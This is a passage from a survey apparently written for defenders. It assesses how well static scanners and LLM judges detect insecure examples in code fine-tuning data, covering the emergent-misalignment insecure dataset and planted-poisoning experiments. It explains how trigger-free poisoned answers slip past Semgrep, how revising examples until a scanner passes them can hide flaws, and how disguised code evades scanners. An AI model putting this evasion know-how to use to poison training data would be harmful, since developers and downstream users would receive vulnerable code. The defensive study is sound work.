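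If most of the flaws are blatant, a few simple rules might catch a large share of them. A sixth of the 6,000 examples, or 1,000, give everyone full access to a file. Bandit's permission test should flag nearly all of these, so that one rule would have a recall of about 17%. CodeQL's default suite would flag none of them for the permission change. Careful code rarely grants such access, so Bandit's flags should also separate the insecure set from clean code quite well.

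However, scanners can miss what makes a flaw blatant to a person. The permission change stands out to a reader because the user only wanted to copy a file. Bandit doesn't compare the code with the request, so it would give the same warning if the user had asked for a folder that everyone could edit. A reader might also find it outrageous that an answer drops a login check the user had asked for, while all three scanners pass it without a warning.

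A scan could help settle the dispute by showing which rules the insecure set triggers, and how often. If the commenter is right, the mix should resemble that of ordinary GitHub code, with plenty of SQL injection. If the author is right, it should lean heavily toward permission changes and other calls the task didn't need.

### Scoring insecurity with a language model

Researchers who work with this dataset have mostly used language models, not scanners, to judge code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, GPT-4o receives a request and the code written for it, and rates the code from 0 ("totally secure") to 100 ("totally insecure"). It must ignore ordinary bugs, and it must give a number even when unsure, so as not to miss any harmful cases.

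The researchers calculate the final score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigns to each. If it puts 60% on a rating of 90 and 40% on a rating of 20, the score is 62. A middling score can therefore mean either that the code is moderately insecure or that GPT-4o split its probability between high and low ratings.

The researchers used the score to compare models on 100 coding requests held out from training, mostly for small web applications, and on general programming exercises. One model had trained on the insecure set with an added instruction describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that instruction, it showed little broad misalignment but still wrote highly insecure code on the held-out requests, and less insecure code on the exercises. Models trained on the educational set wrote insecure code at about the same rate as models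 trained on the insecure set.

The score is suited to comparing models because a judge that is too harsh will usually be too harsh on all of them. It doesn't measure what share of the 6,000 training answers are insecure, because the researchers scored what the models wrote, not the training data. Their description of the judge also doesn't mention any check against human labels.

*CIPHER* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate such a judge might be. It uses GPT-4o to look for 58 types of vulnerability in cryptographic code and takes a majority vote over several passes. On an expert-checked sample, the judge had 85% recall and 87% precision. This task is probably easier than an open-ended search for any security flaw, because it covers a single subject and uses a fixed list.

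A model's verdict on whether code is secure depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade code from a small model. The prompt named the security concern, gave one secure and one insecure answer, and asked which the new code resembled. The researchers found careful phrasing necessary because Gemini otherwise flagged minor flaws and judged all code to be insecure. The judge in *Inoculation Prompting* has no such examples to compare with, and its instructions push it toward caution, so it might give high scores to many answers in the secure set too.

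Unlike a scanner, a language model can process the request along with the code, so it could detect that nobody asked for open permissions or that an address check is supposed to cover the whole address. But it may flag the same familiar calls that scanner rules look for. If its judgments were the only ground truth, mistakes it shares with a scanner could make the scanner look more accurate than it is.

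### The missing scan

No one appears to have published results from running Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL on the insecure and secure sets. This is surprising, since the data is public and Bandit could probably scan it in minutes.

*SecDrift* (2026), a study of AI-generated code, offers a method to follow. It ran Bandit and Semgrep with full rule sets on every sample, counted a sample as flagged if either tool reported a finding, and used the rule IDs to match findings to CWE types. Of the 515 flagged samples, 514 had a finding for the weakness the task was designed to test. Bandit flagged all 515, and Semgrep also flagged 363 of them. The study calls its result a flag rate and distinguishes code that no scanner flagged from code that is secure.

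For the insecure and secure sets, a useful run would need a few additions:

- Join each answer to its template when the answer leaves the template out, and count the files that fail to parse.
- Record whether each finding falls on a line from the template or on a line that the answer added. A warning about the user's own code says little about the answer.
- Run CodeQL with both its default and extended suites, and freeze the Semgrep rules.
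- Report the results with and without the permission rule.

The last of these could considerably inflate a scanner's overall recall. Suppose Bandit flagged half of the insecure set, and a sixth of the set consisted of permission changes that it always caught. Its recall on the rest would be only 40%, which is the more relevant figure for a dataset with different flaws.

With 6,000 examples in each set, chance would move a flag rate by little more than one percentage point. Incorrect labels are a bigger worry, because answers in the secure set may contain accidental flaws. Security reviewers would need to label a random sample from each set without seeing the scanner results. Labeling 300 answers per set would estimate the share of insecure answers to within about six percentage points and show how many of the flaws have a pattern that a scanner rule could match.

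## How scanners perform on code whose security is known

Researchers have tested scanners on several collections of Python programs whose security is known, most of them written by language models, and the results vary widely. One group ran Semgrep and Bandit with the same rules on three benchmarks. Among programs written by one model, the scanners flagged 4% of the insecure ones on one benchmark and 94% on another. Where they caught nearly all the insecure programs, they also flagged most of the safe ones.

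### Tests against human labels

In *DeVAIC*, Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) gave 125 short requests to each of four AI coding tools, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Three people with a security background checked all 500 resulting Python snippets and judged 271 vulnerable. They disagreed on about 2% of the snippets and settled those by discussion.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used a larger collection of 1,080 samples, ten for each of 108 tasks. GPT-4o had written the samples for an earlier study, criticizing and revising its own code as it went. One trained reviewer labeled every sample, and a second labeled one sample per task. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The reviewers found 39% of the samples vulnerable.

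Both papers report recall and precision, from which the false-positive rate can be calculated. In the first test, for example, Bandit's recall was 62%, so it flagged about 168 of the 271 vulnerable snippets. Its precision was 84%, so it flagged about 200 snippets in all. The other 32 were among the 229 safe snippets, a false-positive rate of 14%.

| Test | Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate (derived) |
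|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Bandit | 62% | 14% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Semgrep | 58% | 7% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | CodeQL | 39% | 8% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 54% | 31% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |

The two tests agree fairly well on recall, but they aren't fully independent because both took most or all of their tasks from the same two collections of security-related prompts, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval. The second test's CodeQL figures are also a little uncertain. Firouzi and Ghafari state that CodeQL's results matched the human labels on 61% of samples, but the recall and precision they report imply about 68%.

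Semgrep's false-positive rate is much higher in the second test, probably in good part because the two tests labelled code differently. Cotroneo's evaluators looked for any vulnerability, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked only for the one weakness each task targets. If an answer to a password-storage task stores passwords properly but contains an SQL injection vulnerability, those reviewers would label it secure, and a correct warning about the SQL would probably count as a false positive. Both scanners often reported weaknesses other than the target, and nobody checked whether those reports were right.

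Semgrep classed 60% of the 1,080 samples as secure and the reviewers classed 61% as secure, but the totals were close only because Semgrep's errors canceled out. It missed roughly 190 vulnerable samples and flagged roughly 200 secure ones. Its flag rate was therefore close to the actual share of insecure samples only by coincidence.

Adding CodeQL's flags to Semgrep's would have caught few more vulnerable samples. Firouzi and Ghafari report that the two tools caught 30% of the vulnerable samples when both had to flag a sample. This implies that accepting a flag from either tool would give a recall of about 58%, four points higher than Semgrep alone, and a false-positive rate of about 36%. Requiring both tools to agree would cut the false-positive rate to about 6%.

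One flaw the scanners missed closely resembles the company-address check in the insecure set. GPT-4o wrote a function with a regular expression meant to allow redirects only to example.com. An address like `https://example.com@evil.com` may still get through, because a browser treats the part before the `@` as a username and visits evil.com. CodeQL's query for hostname patterns checks for an unescaped dot, a different mistake. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure too, and identified the problem only after the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects.

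In the 2024 test, 65 of the 500 snippets lacked an import statement, and Cotroneo and colleagues added the missing lines before running the established scanners. Their recall figures therefore come from better conditions than a scan of the unmodified answers would offer. Bandit and CodeQL reported nothing for one snippet that calls `yaml.load`, which can run commands hidden in a data file, without importing `yaml`. The relevant rules, unlike Bandit's file-permission test, probably check whether the program has imported the library. Cotroneo and colleagues instead write that the tools can't build a syntax tree without the import, but that is probably wrong, since Python code parses without its imports.

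Cotroneo and colleagues wrote their own scanner for incomplete code, DeVAIC, which reached 92% recall and 97% precision. DeVAIC had a considerable advantage, because they derived its rules partly from vulnerable samples in SecurityEval, which also supplied prompts for the test.

### The same rules on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit on code by three models: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks, each with its own oracle:

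- SecEvalPlus has 140 short tasks built around common weakness types. A program is insecure if it fails any of the task's security tests.
- BaxBench asks for web applications, and the researchers used 84 of its Python tasks. An application is insecure if an automated exploit succeeds against it while it runs.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks in the version they used. GPT-5.1 reads each program and decides whether it contains a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

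These comparisons include only working programs and count a program as flagged if either scanner flagged it. The results include recall and precision but not the false-positive rate, which can again be calculated from the reported numbers. On BaxBench, DeepSeek wrote 166 working applications over three runs, and exploits succeeded against 68 (41.0%) of them. The scanners flagged 57 applications, of which 22 were exploitable and 35 were among the 98 that withstood the exploits.

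| Benchmark | Model | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Safe programs flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 1 of 13 (7.7%) |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 227 (5.3%) | 3 of 53 (5.7%) |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) |
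| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 3 of 4 (75.0%) |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 85 of 105 (81.0%) | 54 of 76 (71.1%) |

In almost every row, the scanners flagged secure and insecure code at similar rates. On BaxBench, they flagged DeepSeek's safe applications slightly more often than its exploitable ones, which is consistent with most of the flags coming from a network setting that every task requires. On RiskyPy, they flagged insecure programs 8 to 10 percentage points more often than secure ones for all three models. The consistency suggests a small but real difference, though the DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B rows pool three runs of the same tasks, so they provide less evidence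 than the same number of independent programs would.

Deleting the flagged programs would help a developer very little. On SecEvalPlus, it would lower the insecure share of DeepSeek's programs from 62.0% to 61.5%. On RiskyPy, it would lower the share from 45% to 27%, but would remove 189 of the 211 programs.

The results make it just as hard to decide whether to accept a whole dataset by its flag rate. Safe code from a single model was flagged 2% of the time on one benchmark and 86% of the time on another. The task appears to affect the flag rate far more than the security of the answer does, so the baseline would have to come from safe answers to very similar requests.

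The RiskyPy figures depend on GPT-5.1's security labels, which are debatable. Two experienced software engineers checked 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 33. One called 30 of the programs secure, and the other 17. GPT-5.1 agreed with each of them a little under three-quarters of the time. But the scanners would perform poorly here even with better labels, because they flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs. If 45% of those programs were insecure, a scanner that caught every one of them would also have flagged 81% of the safe programs. If 66% were insecure, the share that the stricter engineer found in the sample, the figure would still be 69%.

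### Code that a model wrote to satisfy a scanner

Lunghi and colleagues ran these tests as part of a study of whether scanner warnings can help a model write safer code. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program every time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method, Comment, puts the warning in a code comment instead. They also tried two versions of an older method, FDSP, one using Bandit and the other Semgrep. FDSP waits for the finished program and then asks the model for repairs until the scanner finds nothing.

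On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no scanner flags was significantly higher than for unguided code in all 12 combinations of four methods and three models, by between 12 and 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to GPT-5.1, rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. Steering raised DeepSeek's share from 10% to 57% on the scanners' measure, but only from 52.5% to 64.4% on GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek reached 63.5% on GPT-5.1's measure when it criticized and revised its own code without a scanner.

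In the other ten comparisons, the main problem was often broken code rather than a lack of security benefit. The share of programs that GPT-5.1 judged secure, whether or not they worked, rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and stayed level in the remaining one. With Qwen2.5-72B, FDSP raised this share from 42% to 70%, while the share of working programs fell from 83% to 52%. Guided programs tended to be safer, but partly because many of them no longer worked.

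In roughly 9% to 12% of the RiskyPy cases where a Semgrep rule had interrupted Steering, the finished program worked and no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. The remaining flaw may not be the one Semgrep first reported, so these figures are an upper limit on how often the guidance hid a flaw from Semgrep without fixing it.

This matters for training data because a supplier could easily have a model write examples and revise them until Semgrep no longer flags them. A buyer would then learn almost nothing from running Semgrep again. Switching to Bandit might not help much either. Lunghi and colleagues note that the two scanners share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, such as `eval`, `pickle` and shell commands, and that their flag rates on RiskyPy rose and fell together.

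### Exploits in files that passed

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for working exploits in files that the scanners had passed. They collected 1,355 Python files: 121 from SecurityEval, 424 vulnerable programs that a language model had written for a dataset by CyberNative, and 810 from RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for testing coding agents. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 701 of the files, counting any finding at any severity, and passed the other 654.

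GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then searched each clean file for weaknesses and compared its findings with MITRE's definitions. It did this five times per file, and the researchers kept only the suspected weaknesses that came up in at least three runs, which left 394 in 235 files. A second agent running the same model wrote exploits for each one and ran them in an isolated container, again five times. The researchers counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three runs succeeded.

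The exploits confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the clean ones. Partial successes bring the total to 95 files (14.5%). Nobody knows how many of the other clean files are secure. The exploit stage skipped the 419 files in which GPT-5.4-nano had found nothing, and a failed exploit doesn't prove that code is safe, particularly when the exploit ran in a container with no network access.

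Nobody checked whether the 701 flags were right, so they don't directly give a recall figure. If the exploits worked, the scanners missed at least 83 insecure files, so their recall was at most 89% (701 of 784). If all 1,355 files were insecure, recall was 52%. Recall could be even lower if some of the flagged files were insecure only in ways the scanners didn't report.

Pourleyli and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the headline rate. RedCode supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, so the result mostly describes one adversarial benchmark. On SecurityEval, which is closer to ordinary coding tasks, exploits confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The same model also proposed the weaknesses and tested them, so it may have confirmed its own mistakes. All 29 suspected cases of two types of weak randomness passed the exploit test. The researchers point out that "exploiting"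 these often only means showing that the program uses a random number generator not designed for security, which the model could already detect from the code.

The confirmed weaknesses do show which types the scanners overlook. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported any of the following types anywhere in the 1,355 files:

| Weakness | Confirmed cases in clean files |
|---|---|
| CWE-338, random number generator too weak for security | 15 |
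| CWE-916, password hash that is too quick to compute | 9 |
| CWE-73, outsider can control a file name or path | 6 |
| CWE-770, no limit on the resources a request can use | 6 |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 6 |

Labelling may partly explain the result in the first row. Bandit reported CWE-330, a closely related type of weak randomness, in other files, so it might have labelled some cases of CWE-338 as CWE-330. But the 15 files in the table had no findings at all, so the scanners still missed them. Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) had the most confirmed cases, with 27. Bandit covers some flaws of that type, but most depend on quantities that don't appear in the code, as the section on scanner rules explained.

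### The cost of exploit testing

Scanning all 1,355 files took 77 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds per file. The search by GPT-5.4-nano took 10.5 hours and the exploit tests another 18.2 hours. Together they took 28.7 hours and used 96.3 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes).

Spread over the 83 files with a confirmed exploit, that comes to about 21 minutes and 1.2 million tokens per file. At the same pace, testing 6,000 clean examples one after another would take about 11 days. A developer could run many tests at once, so token use is probably the more important limit. A typical exploit run took about 25 seconds, but the slowest took more than 20 minutes.

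Pourleyli and colleagues recommend exploit testing only for selected files. Training data adds another reason to be selective, because a short answer usually comes without the surrounding program. The exploit agent might have to invent a database or a web server, and the verdict would then depend on what it invented.

A developer could save most of the money by stopping after a model has read the code, but would lose the main advantage of exploits, which is that they filter out false alarms. When Cotroneo and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge their 500 snippets, its recall was 76%, higher than that of any of the established scanners, but its precision implies that it flagged about 35% of the safe snippets. Current models are far stronger, so this result is weak evidence of how well the approach would work now.

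### Why recall runs from 4% to 94%

Recall on DeepSeek's programs was 4% on SecEvalPlus and 94% on RiskyPy. Lunghi and colleagues used the same scanners, rules and models for both, so these can't explain the gap, but the tasks, the flaws that the tasks provoke and the oracle all differed.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) built *RiskyPy* by listing 12 risky areas of programming, such as shell commands and database access, and having a DeepSeek model write tasks that combine up to three of them. GPT-4o-mini then solved each task. If neither Bandit nor Semgrep found a problem in the solution, DeepSeek rewrote the task to encourage riskier choices, and the researchers dropped the task after three failed rewrites. High recall on a benchmark built this way mainly reflects how the tasks were selected.

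The selection by scanner was only part of the reason, though. It eliminated just 12 of the researchers' 298 initial combinations of areas. They dropped far more tasks earlier because a small model couldn't solve them. When two other small models attempted those rejected tasks, Bandit still flagged about 70% of their programs, compared with 90% to 95% on the tasks the researchers kept. Programs that run shell commands and load outside data seem to trigger warnings however the researchers choose them, which would also explain why so many safe programs on RiskyPy have flags.

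*PyFlow* (2026) shows that scanners' recall can change substantially from one collection of code to another, even when the kinds of flaw stay the same. It runs several scanners with default settings on two collections that cover the same six types of weakness, both assembled by Liu, Wang and colleagues for *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*. One has 120 vulnerable programs that a language model wrote, each paired with a safe version that a person made by fixing the flaw. The other has 108 publicly reported vulnerabilities from real Python projects, most of them with the corrected version.

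| Scanner | Recall on synthetic programs | Recall on real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 31.8% |
| Bandit | 40.0% | 27.8% |

A program that a model writes to demonstrate a flaw probably contains the textbook version of it, while a flaw in a real project may span several files. The insecure set falls somewhere in between, because a model wrote the answers but they had to look like help with somebody's task.

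The safe twins were wrongly flagged much less often than the safe programs in RiskyPy. The precision figures imply that Semgrep wrongly flagged about 13% of the fixed synthetic programs and about 23% of the corrected real ones. The difference is partly because a warning in this test counts only if it names the right type of flaw in the right place, whereas Lunghi and colleagues counted any warning anywhere in the program. A filter that deletes every flagged example also acts on any warning, so its false-positive rate would be higher than these figures suggest.

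The oracle can change the result even when the code and the warnings are identical. The `yaml.load` snippet from the 2024 test loads a fixed string about an iPhone, so nobody could attack it as written. Cotroneo and colleagues still label it vulnerable because the function is dangerous with untrusted data. A scanner that flags the snippet is therefore correct under their label, but the same flag would be a false positive under an exploit test like BaxBench's. Security tests like those in SecEvalPlus can lower recall, because a program may fail one for accepting an input that it should have rejected, and no scanner rule specifies which inputs a particular function should reject.

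Scanners miss almost all flaws of some types, whichever oracle is used. In one of the real vulnerabilities in *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026), more than 200 entry points to a program lacked a permission check. Bandit warned about a password-like key in the code but reported nothing about the missing checks. Even when a scanner has rules for a type of flaw, they may not cover every form of it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of code it describes as vulnerable that neither CodeQL's default nor its extended rules for command injection flag.

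Selecting tasks by scanner inflates recall for the same reason. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues report that four weakness types, including command injection and SQL injection, account for 61% of the findings in RiskyPy, and that missing authorization never appears. A task whose only likely flaw was a missing permission check would have produced no warning and been excluded. SecEvalPlus kept such tasks, and Lunghi and colleagues attribute its few scanner flags to weaknesses with no recognizable pattern in the code.

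Rule sets also affect the results, though they can't account for most of the spread. Cotroneo and colleagues ran Semgrep with 1,291 rules, while Lunghi and colleagues used 225, only 11 of which ever interrupted Steering. Bandit flagged 90% to 95% of the RiskyPy programs from two small models, and Semgrep flagged about two-thirds of the same programs. The scanners' ranking also changes between tests, as Bandit had the highest recall of the three in the 2024 test and the lowest in *PyFlow*.

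Longer programs also give a scanner more chances to flag them, since one finding is enough. DeepSeek's answers averaged 167 tokens on SecEvalPlus and 445 on RiskyPy. But length can't be the main cause, because DeepSeek's BaxBench applications averaged 799 tokens and drew far fewer flags than its RiskyPy programs.

The tests against human labels, especially the 2024 one, are probably the best guide to how scanners would perform on the insecure set. The snippets in the 2024 test are short Python answers to plain requests, many for small Flask applications, and a few change file permissions. Its evaluators judged whether the code was insecure rather than whether they could break into it, which suits training data better. Recall ranged from 39% for CodeQL to 62% for Bandit. Bandit's recall could be higher on the insecure set because a large share of that set changes permissions, but it could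 be lower if answers are scanned without their imports.

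## Scans of training sets with insecure examples planted in them

A developer who screens a training set must find insecure examples among safe ones, often without knowing whether there are any. Improta (2025) ran the closest published test of this task in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, planting insecure answers in a set of 1,200 Python training examples and scanning the whole set with Semgrep. Semgrep caught about 60% of the planted answers, but it also flagged 91 examples in a version of the set with nothing planted in it.

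### The planted sets

The experiment concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into data that somebody else will train on. Here, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and replaces the secure answer with an insecure one that does the same job. Many poisoning attacks rely on a trigger, such as a rare word in the request that switches the bad behavior on, but this one does not.

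For *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues built the original dataset, PoisonPy, from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, the two collections used in most of the tests against human labels. They cut the code into short snippets and wrote a secure version of each vulnerable one, following MITRE's advice for that type of weakness. In one pair, the request is for a secure SSL context, which holds the settings for an encrypted connection. The secure answer checks the other computer's name and certificate, and the insecure answer differs by two words that turn off both checks.

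Improta enlarged the collection to 375 such pairs, plus 960 examples that have only a secure answer, and reworded requests that revealed the flaw. The clean training set appears to contain all 960 together with the secure answers from 240 pairs. Improta then planted 60, 120, 180 and 240 insecure answers. The paper describes these as additions, but its accuracy figures fit only if the total stays at 1,200, so each insecure answer must have replaced a secure one, presumably from the same pair.

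### What Semgrep caught

| Planted answers | Caught | Missed | Safe examples flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 58% | 30% |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 61% | 54% |
| 180 (15%) | about 110 | about 70 | about 52 | 61% | 68% |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 62% | 80% |

The approximate counts in the 15% row follow from the rounded recall and precision.

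Recall hardly changes as the share of planted code rises, so Semgrep is about as likely to miss an insecure answer in the 20% set as in the 5% set. Improta concludes that detection improves as the share rises, but precision increases mainly because insecure code is more prevalent. The design also raises precision, because each planted answer replaces a safe twin, and Semgrep flags safe twins more often than other safe code. If Semgrep had kept flagging safe code at the clean set's rate of 7.6%, precision in the 20% set would have been 67%.

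Improta calls 20% unrealistically high and notes that real attacks succeed with less than 3%, where only about one flag in five would be correct.

Deleting everything Semgrep flagged in the 5% set would remove 115 examples and leave 1,085, of which 25 would be insecure. Those 25 may well be enough for the attack to work. In the 2023 experiments by Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 20 planted examples (2.9% of the data) made CodeT5+, a small code-writing model, produce vulnerable code for 33% to 41% of the relevant test requests, up from zero. However, those 20 examples all came from one broad group of flaws, while the 25 left here would probably be a mixture.

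### Flags on safe twins

The counts also allow a calculation that the paper doesn't make. Semgrep flagged 91 safe examples in the clean set. Once insecure answers had replaced 240 safe twins, it flagged 38 of the remaining 960 safe examples. If those 960 stayed the same throughout, the other 53 flags were on the twins:

$$\text{twins: } \frac{91-38}{240} \approx 22\% \qquad \text{other safe code: } \frac{38}{960} \approx 4\%$$

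The twin figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Each successive batch of 60 twins gives a rate between 17% and 30%, so no single batch explains the result. The 4% is similar to the 6% of ordinary Python functions that Bandit flagged in *Taught by the Flawed* (2025).

Twins draw flags because they do the same risky things as the insecure versions. Here is an invented fix for a command injection flaw:

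```python
if host in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
    subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
```

The first line allows only names on a fixed list, but a rule that matches `shell=True` flags the code with or without that line. The SSL pair is easier for a scanner because the fix changes the settings a rule would check.

*SBVUL* (2026) examined 200 vulnerable functions, which appear to be C or C++. In 56% of them, the patch left every exploitable statement unchanged, often just adding a check in front. A scanner will tend to flag both the vulnerable and patched versions of these functions, or neither.

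Some of the 53 flags may be correct, because Improta wrote each twin to fix a known weakness and the code could still contain another.

Twins make up a fifth of the clean set but account for 58% of its flags. A developer who deleted every flagged example would lose code that does risky things safely, arguably the code most worth keeping.

The twins also make it harder to decide whether to accept or reject a whole set. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) treats this decision as a statistical test of whether a suspect batch has a higher flag rate than a reference batch, and it uses Bandit and Semgrep as baselines for its own method. In Improta's data, the clean set raises 91 flags and the set with 120 planted answers raises 135, but 1,200 safe examples without twins would raise only about 48. Secure answers to risky tasks therefore add about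 as many flags as 120 planted insecure answers, so the reference batch needs a similar share of risky tasks to the suspect batch.

### Other comparisons of flawed and fixed code

Scanners sometimes separate flawed code from fixed code less well than this. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) scanned 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half vulnerable and half taken after a fix. They counted security warnings anywhere in the files that the fix touched. The table compares their results with Improta's and with those for the synthetic programs from *PyFlow*. The *PyFlow* rates for fixed code are calculated from its precision and recall.

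| Test | Scanner | Insecure code flagged | Fixed code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta | Semgrep | 62% | 22% |
| *PyFlow* | Semgrep | 66% | 13% |
| *PyFlow* | Bandit | 40% | 17% |
| *PyFlow* | CodeQL | 41% | 8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Semgrep | 47% | 48% |
| Tang and colleagues | CodeQL (2026 release) | 21% | 21% |

*PyFlow* counts a warning only if it matches the known flaw, which lowers its rates for fixed code.

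In the C and C++ test, the flags did not indicate whether a flaw had been fixed. One generic Semgrep rule produced 63% of the findings that counted. In a case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about the same line before and after the fix, because the fix dealt with an empty header elsewhere in the code. Improta's result is probably the better guide for fine-tuning data, because a short training answer contains much less code unrelated to the flaw than a long source file does.

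Tang and colleagues also found parser or timeout messages in 79% of Semgrep's runs. Semgrep reported success on every run, so such failures are easy to miss.

### Detection from a model's internal representations

Improta also tried two methods that need a model trained on the suspect data. Both assume that planted examples produce unusual values in the numbers the model uses to represent its inputs. Spectral signature analysis finds the directions in which those numbers vary most and treats the examples furthest out along them as planted. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups and treats one as suspect.

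Clustering and spectral analysis both did worse than Semgrep. In the 5% set, Semgrep flagged 115 examples, 35 of which were planted. Spectral analysis worked best with CodeT5+, where it flagged about 120 examples, about 17 of which were planted. In the 20% set, Semgrep's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70. The best score was 0.40 for clustering and 0.34 for spectral analysis.

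Judging from its figures, the spectral method picked out about 120 examples in nearly every run, even on clean data, so it probably had a fixed quota of one in ten. With that quota, it could have caught at most half of 240 planted answers. The quota doesn't explain its poor results with CodeBERT, an older model. When 20% of the examples were planted, only about 3% of those it picked with CodeBERT were planted ones, far worse than picking at random. Clustering was also erratic, flagging anywhere from 1% to 61% of the examples in clean data, depending on the model and settings.

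Improta's explanation is that planted examples without a trigger leave no distinct pattern to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for text, with most filter configurations detecting no planted examples and a best F1 score of 0.378.

The models may be partly responsible for the poor results. The versions of CodeT5+ and AST-T5 that Improta used have fewer than 230 million parameters, and neither detection method learns from labeled examples. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can separate vulnerable from secure code using a language model's internal states, but training the classifier requires labeled code. Gradient scoring, which Reddy and colleagues used on the insecure set, also requires a trained model.

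### Later work on planted code

No later paper appears to have repeated Improta's scan with Bandit or CodeQL, although the data is public. *Train in Vain* (2026) used CodeQL on Java code with changes planted to spoil the data for anyone who trains on it without permission. The changes are not security flaws, and the programs still work. CodeQL flagged 4.3% of the 984 samples both before and after the changes, all under one rule. This is unsurprising because CodeQL's rules describe security flaws, not signs of tampering.

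An attacker could also disguise a real flaw. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which code disguised this way evaded Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit.

Their own tool, CodeScan, tests the trained model rather than the data. It has the model complete many harmless pieces of code, searches the completions for a recurring structure, and uses a language model to judge whether that structure is vulnerable. CodeScan was right about more than 97% of 117 models. However, the user must choose which types of flaw to look for, and the method depends on the model repeating a planted pattern. It might therefore work poorly on a model trained on the insecure set, which contains many different flaws.

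### How far the result applies to the insecure set

Improta's planted answers look much like the insecure set, and Reddy and colleagues compare emergent misalignment to poisoning with harmless-looking examples. But Improta didn't test for misalignment. The three models turn short descriptions into code, so the usual test questions, on topics such as wishes and husbands, would have made little sense. The models' age and size don't affect the Semgrep result, because Semgrep scans only the data.

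The choice of flaws is a bigger concern. SecurityEval and LLMSecEval are based partly on documentation from CodeQL and from SonarSource, which makes code scanners. Scanner developers had therefore already described many of the flaws, which probably raises recall. PoisonPy's 24 weakness types also leave out missing authorization (CWE-862), which scanners rarely catch, and incorrect permissions (CWE-732), the closest match for a flaw that may appear in a sixth of the insecure set. Improta kept the same proportions of weakness types when enlarging the dataset, so these gaps probably remain.

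Semgrep's recall here is close to the 54% and 58% it reached against human labels, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the tests share a lot of source material. The dataset's small size matters less, since 240 planted answers are enough to estimate recall to within about six percentage points.

Improta left out Bandit and CodeQL, saying that such tools often need code that compiles. Bandit actually needs only code that parses. Because it was left out, the effect of its permission rule on data like this remains untested.

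The planted sets are also at most 20% insecure, whereas the insecure set is 100% insecure. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure. A set like Improta's might therefore cause little visible misalignment even without a filter.

The false-positive rate on twins may be the most useful number to carry over. The tasks in the secure set are much like those in the insecure set, so 22% is a more plausible starting estimate of the secure set's false-positive rate than 4%.

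## How often scanners flag ordinary code, and how often they are wrong

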